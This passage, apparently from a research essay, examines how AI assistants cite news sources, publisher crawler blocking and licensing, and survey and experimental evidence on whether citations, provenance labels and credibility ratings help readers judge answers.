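Shetty told Arnould's interviewer that a publisher can keep its work out of ChatGPT's search by blocking OpenAI's crawlers in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may read. A publisher can also allow the crawler used to display content in search while refusing to let its content be used for training. Shetty said in January 2026 that OpenAI was not considering paying per crawl.

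The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, found in 2026 that the BBC, which had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, was absent from ChatGPT's answers to questions about UK news. The Guardian, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, appeared in more than half the answers. A Briton who relied on ChatGPT would have seen nothing from the country's largest news organisation and no explanation for its absence.

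The two cases don't show how much the licence matters. The Guardian's website has no paywall and other sites link to it often, so it might have ranked well without one. The effect of the block is clearer, although blocking was the BBC's own decision. The block may also have affected other tests, such as Suzgun and colleagues' questions, which all came from BBC stories. GPT-5 did worse on them than four competitors, and a model that can't open the original story has to find the same facts elsewhere.

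A publisher rarely gains much bargaining power by blocking an assistant on its own. If a local newspaper blocks an assistant, the assistant can use a rewrite of the same story on another site, and the user may not notice the difference. Only a publisher with facts that nobody else has can expect its block to matter to the company that runs the assistant. When thousands of publishers negotiate together, the company has fewer substitutes, which is a strong argument for a collective. Until the publishers and the company agree on terms, though, each block reduces the competition that free partisan pages face.

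In January 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to attribute publishers' content properly in its AI results. It also proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without disappearing from ordinary search. The second measure would help publishers bargain, because they could block Google's use of their content in AI Overviews without losing their search traffic.

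Requiring assistants to name their sources would help readers when an assistant would otherwise use a page without naming it. It would do little about the Beacon, because ChatGPT did name it. To prevent laundering, an assistant would also have to report what it knows about the publisher, such as that the site is five weeks old and lists no owner.

### Whether reliable answers will cost extra

If good answers need better models, more searches and licensed journalism, companies may offer them only to people who pay. Others would get quick answers from free pages, with ads underneath. In Vykopal and colleagues' test, GPT-5 cited credible sources more often in its slower mode. That mode uses more computing power, so companies have a reason to ration it.

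Licensing costs support the same conclusion. NewsGuard would pass on to publishers up to $3 a month, or $36 a year, for each subscriber to its chatbot. In August, ChatGPT's advertising brought in revenue at an annual rate of less than $1 per weekly user, far too little to cover such payments.

Collective licensing would be cheaper per user. Mather Economics, which analyses the publishing business, estimates that publishers could receive 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue (cited in Guaglione). At 15%, an assistant that earned $100 million a year would pay $15 million. If 3,000 publishers shared that equally, each would get $5,000 a year before the collective's own costs, enough to help a small paper but not to pay for a reporter.

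Competition could discourage companies from giving good answers to paying users and poor ones to free users. If better answers make free users more valuable to advertisers, a company has a reason to improve the free version too. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that the evidence doesn't yet support this possibility. OpenAI still sells several levels of service, and Meta charges for heavier use of its most demanding features. Rising advertising revenue alone would not be enough evidence, because it could come from more users or more ads. The paper suggests testing whether better service raises revenue per interaction.

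Free assistants have improved, judging by the BBC's two rounds of tests. Free users may always get worse answers than paying users, even as those answers improve every year. A gap would matter most where one person's mistake affects others, as in an election, because people decide how much to pay for accuracy without counting its value to everyone else.

Some of the most important answers are also among the cheapest to get right. States publish voting deadlines for free, and the data OpenAI arranged to get from the nonprofit Democracy Works can serve free users as easily as subscribers. Getting the tram vote right costs more, because somebody has to pay a reporter to attend the council meeting.

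## What readers do with citations, labels and ratings

A company has less reason to cut corners when its users are likely to notice. That depends largely on how they use the links, labels and ratings that come with an answer. In surveys, a fair number of people say they follow the links, but browsing records show that very few do. In experiments, most of these signals make people trust an answer more, but few help them tell a good answer from a bad one.

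### What people say

The Reuters Institute at Oxford University publishes a large international survey each year, the Digital News Report. A chapter of the latest edition, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is highest in the youngest age group (17%, against 5% in the oldest) and among people who already follow the news closely.

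Trust in news from chatbots is low, at 20% of people, compared with 37% who trust most news in general. It is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't. Using chatbots may have increased people's trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to try them, but a survey taken at one time can't show which.

In 27 of the countries and regions surveyed, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The chatbot figure is lower mainly because only 9% of these respondents use chatbots for news. Dividing 4% by 9% suggests that more than four in ten of those chatbot users say they click through regularly. They are also more likely than search users to say they click to verify the news or to learn about the source.

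The Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, commissioned Ipsos to survey 1,000 people in the UK, and the trade magazine Press Gazette published the results in July. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview.

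The same survey found that trust in an answer closely follows trust in the source it cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that trust in the answer was more than 90% when people completely trusted the source, about 25% when they were neutral, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. This result suits AOP, whose members want AI companies to pay them. Reeves also says that premium publishers' names lift trust in the answer, but the correlation doesn't show that. To establish it, researchers would have to show people the same answer with different names attached at random.

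If the pattern is real, it offers some protection against a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon, which few readers would recognise. But according to AOP's summary of the article, people are also more likely to accept an answer without clicking when they trust its source. An assistant is therefore less likely to be caught misquoting the BBC than misquoting an obscure blog.

### What people do

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI Overview. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1% of their visits to results pages that had one.

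The 1% click rate and the 34% in the Ipsos survey come from different countries and measure different things. Some respondents may have meant that they click occasionally. Someone who clicks on 1% of visits has about a one-in-three chance of clicking at least once in 40 visits, and could then truthfully say they use the links. But anyone who thought the question was about a typical answer greatly overestimated how often they click. The Reuters Institute warns that its own figures have this weakness, because people misremember and like to give respectable answers.

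Pew's figure has limits too. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) may have missed some clicks because they collected the search pages again in April, by which time some Overviews could have changed, and recorded at most three cited sources for each. The study also doesn't cover chatbots, whose users may behave differently from Google's.

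Pew also found that people clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits when there was an Overview and 15% when there wasn't. This comparison doesn't show that Overviews caused the drop, because Google displays them for particular kinds of question. A later experiment, described by its researchers on the competition policy website ProMarket, could test the cause because it removed Overviews at random. The researchers recruited more than 1,000 people in early 2026 and used a browser extension to remove Overviews for some of them. Over two weeks, seeing an Overview cut clicks to outside sites by 39.8%.

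Google has since begun giving website owners click-through figures for its AI features. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) describes early reports as mixed, with some owners seeing higher rates than in ordinary search. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports that the combined rate for the AI features across ten sites was less than half the rate for web search, though ten sites are too few to settle the question.

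People who click on a citation don't necessarily check the answer against it. Half of the chatbot users who click through say they want more detail, and they may never compare the article with the answer. People also have little need to open the source for some questions, such as when the library closes. The low click rate matters most for answers that people will act on, such as voting deadlines, but none of these studies reports a separate rate for those.

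### Citations that people don't open

Citations can raise trust even among readers who never open them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a study in which 4,927 US adults read answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, including gun control and vaccines. Some saw the answers with reference links and others without. The links raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it just as much. The effect reached statistical significance on only three of the nine subjects.

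In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw random pages from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Relevant citations raised trust the most, but random ones also raised it, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

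Participants could see a citation's web address by holding the mouse over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%). Answers with random citations lost their advantage when participants looked at the citations. Participants rated these answers 7.55 on average, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance. A glance at the address seems to have been enough to expose an irrelevant link, which is mildly encouraging, but the people who looked may have been more sceptical to begin with.

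A larger dataset suggests that the problem isn't confined to random links. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who put a question to two anonymous assistants and chose the better answer. For 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Supporting citations were associated with winning votes (a coefficient of 0.29, where zero means no association), but the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no detectable effect, although careful readers would have marked an answer down for them.

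These are correlations, and answers with many citations also tend to be long, which voters like. Still, a company that trained its assistant on such votes would teach it to add more links, with little pressure to make sure they support its claims.

### Trust and discernment

A signal that raises trust in everything is not one that helps people separate good answers from bad. Researchers call the ability to separate them discernment. A simple measure is the share of accurate answers that people believe minus the share of inaccurate answers that they believe. Here are invented results for two signals:

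| | Accurate answers believed | Inaccurate answers believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| The same badge on every answer | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| A score that varies with quality | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

A study that used only accurate answers would find that both signals raised belief by 10 points, and might recommend either. To tell them apart, researchers need accurate and inaccurate answers, each with and without the signal, and should assign people to them at random. If *A* is belief in accurate answers, *I* is belief in inaccurate ones, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the signal, the improvement in discernment is

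$$(A_1-A_0)-(I_1-I_0)$$

For the badge this is 10 − 10 = 0, and for the score it is 10 − (−10) = 20 points.

Such a study compares four averages instead of two, so if every rating comes from a different person, it needs about four times as many ratings to detect a change of the same size. It needs fewer if each person rates several answers.

Researchers testing a trust signal also have to assign it as a real system would, mistakes included. Suppose a badge raises belief in any answer that carries it by 15 points. If 80% of accurate answers and 20% of inaccurate ones get the badge, discernment (the gap between belief in accurate and inaccurate answers) improves by 15 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 9 points. If 98% of accurate answers and 95% of inaccurate ones get it, the improvement is less than half a point. The presence of citations is closer to the second case, since most assistants now attach them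 to nearly everything they look up.

A warning's effect also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. Suppose it lowers belief in inaccurate answers by 20 percentage points and in accurate ones by 5. In an experiment where half the answers are wrong, people make 7.5 fewer mistakes per 100 answers. If only 10% are wrong, which is closer to ordinary use, they make 2.5 more, because there are many more accurate answers to doubt. The warning might still be worthwhile if believing a false answer does more harm than doubting a true one, as it would with a voting deadline.

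### Provenance labels, badges and ratings

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Christoph Trattner and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway saw previews of news articles whose pictures had one of three Content Credentials labels or none. On a seven-point scale, a logo alone raised trust in the news outlet by 0.13 points, a label with the picture's source and date by 0.29, and a full account of the picture's origin and editing by 0.50. The labels also made the pictures seem more credible.

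The researchers conclude that news organisations can use such labels to counter AI-generated disinformation, but their experiment didn't include any. They deliberately left out AI-generated pictures and used the same placeholder text in the section on edits throughout. The results therefore show that labels make people more trusting, but not whether people would have trusted a fake any less. Outlets with little public trust, such as The Sun, gained slightly more from the labels than outlets like the BBC. The labels can therefore help an unpopular outlet whether or not it deserves more trust.

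*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that did include deceptive material. In it, 595 people in the US and UK judged pictures and videos in an imitation social media feed, first without provenance records and then with them. The records often corrected false beliefs, especially when they revealed that someone had combined several pictures into one. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some people stopped believing honest pictures, because they took the problem with the record as a sign that the picture was false. Incomplete records will be common for years, so this side effect could be large in practice.

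People make a similar mistake with verified identity, treating it as evidence that a message is accurate. *Virtual lab coats* tested badges confirming that the author of a social media post was who they claimed to be. When a medical post had a badge, readers found both the author and the message more credible, even after the researchers had explained what the badge meant.

Ratings of a source's reliability have done better, at least in the laboratory. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* tested true and false claims, each with and without a credibility badge for the source. The badges raised belief in true claims and lowered belief in false ones. The effects were modest, accounting for roughly 5% of the variation in belief for true claims and 3% for false ones. The benefit also depends on the badges being accurate, since people will presumably follow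 mistaken badges too.

The benefit of labels is harder to find outside the laboratory. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022), Aslett, Guess and colleagues added reliability labels to people's real social media feeds and search results, much as NewsGuard now puts scores beside ChatGPT's citations. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much low-quality news people read. The labels also didn't reduce belief in popular falsehoods about Covid-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement.

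At home, people scroll past information that they would look at in a laboratory study. Ratings might help more in an assistant's answer than in a feed, because the assistant has often chosen sites the reader has never heard of. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by showing people accurate and inaccurate answers with and without ratings.

### If a few readers check for everyone

Defenders of citations can reply that most readers don't need to check. Hardly anyone follows the footnotes in an encyclopedia, but the few who do can correct it for everyone else. By the same reasoning, a 1% click rate might be enough for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users.

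Relying on readers to report errors works for popular questions. Suppose 10,000 people receive the same false claim, 1% open the source, one in ten of those notices the mistake, and one in ten of those reports it. The company can then expect one report. All of these figures except the click rate are invented. If only 50 people ask about a council race, the chance of even one report is about 0.5%. Readers' reports are therefore least likely on thinly covered subjects, where weak sources most easily get into answers.

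Readers who do check can still reach the wrong verdict. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* found that people who searched the web to evaluate false articles could come to believe them more. A data void would produce this result. A reader who opened the Beacon's article would likewise have found that it supported ChatGPT's claim.

Somebody has to verify users' reports before other readers see them. Li and Aral displayed randomly chosen figures for how many users had found an answer helpful, and high figures produced more trust than low ones. An assistant that simply published its users' verdicts would also be open to Sybil attacks.

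Finally, the correction has to reach people who didn't check. An encyclopedia has one article to fix, but an assistant writes a new answer each time, and a claim may appear in some answers and not others, as NPR saw when it repeated a question to ChatGPT. A company would have to apply a correction to the claim or the source, not to one answer, and ideally notify people who had already received the claim.

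Professional checkers meet more of these requirements than ordinary readers do. NPR's reporters had time to investigate, outside experts to consult and an audience for what they found. But reporters can't do this for every council race, and even NPR published its findings weeks after the sites went up.

### If the user's software checks

A browser extension or a second assistant could open every link, compare the cited page with the claim and alert the user only when it found a problem. It would need the full text of each page, including pages behind paywalls and on sites that block automated visitors. Somebody would also have to pay for the extra computing.

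A tool that checks an assistant's sources should be independent of that assistant. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is, according to the Reuters Institute. If they ask the assistant that chose the source, it may repeat any misjudgement that led to the choice. A different company's model is less likely to make the same mistakes, though models trained on similar text will share some of them.

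Above all, the software must raise few false alarms. The checker that Agnoli and colleagues used on health answers wrongly rejected 16 of 67 supported statements and caught 30 of 33 unsupported ones. In an answer with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, a checker with similar error rates would flag about six on average, about four of them wrongly, and users would soon ignore it. A checker that erred on only 2% of supported claims and 2% of unsupported ones would flag about two, and roughly five in six of its flags would be correct.

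Checking claims against the cited pages would not have exposed the Beacon. The software would also have to look up the publisher and show what it found next to the claim, so that readers who never click the citation would see it.
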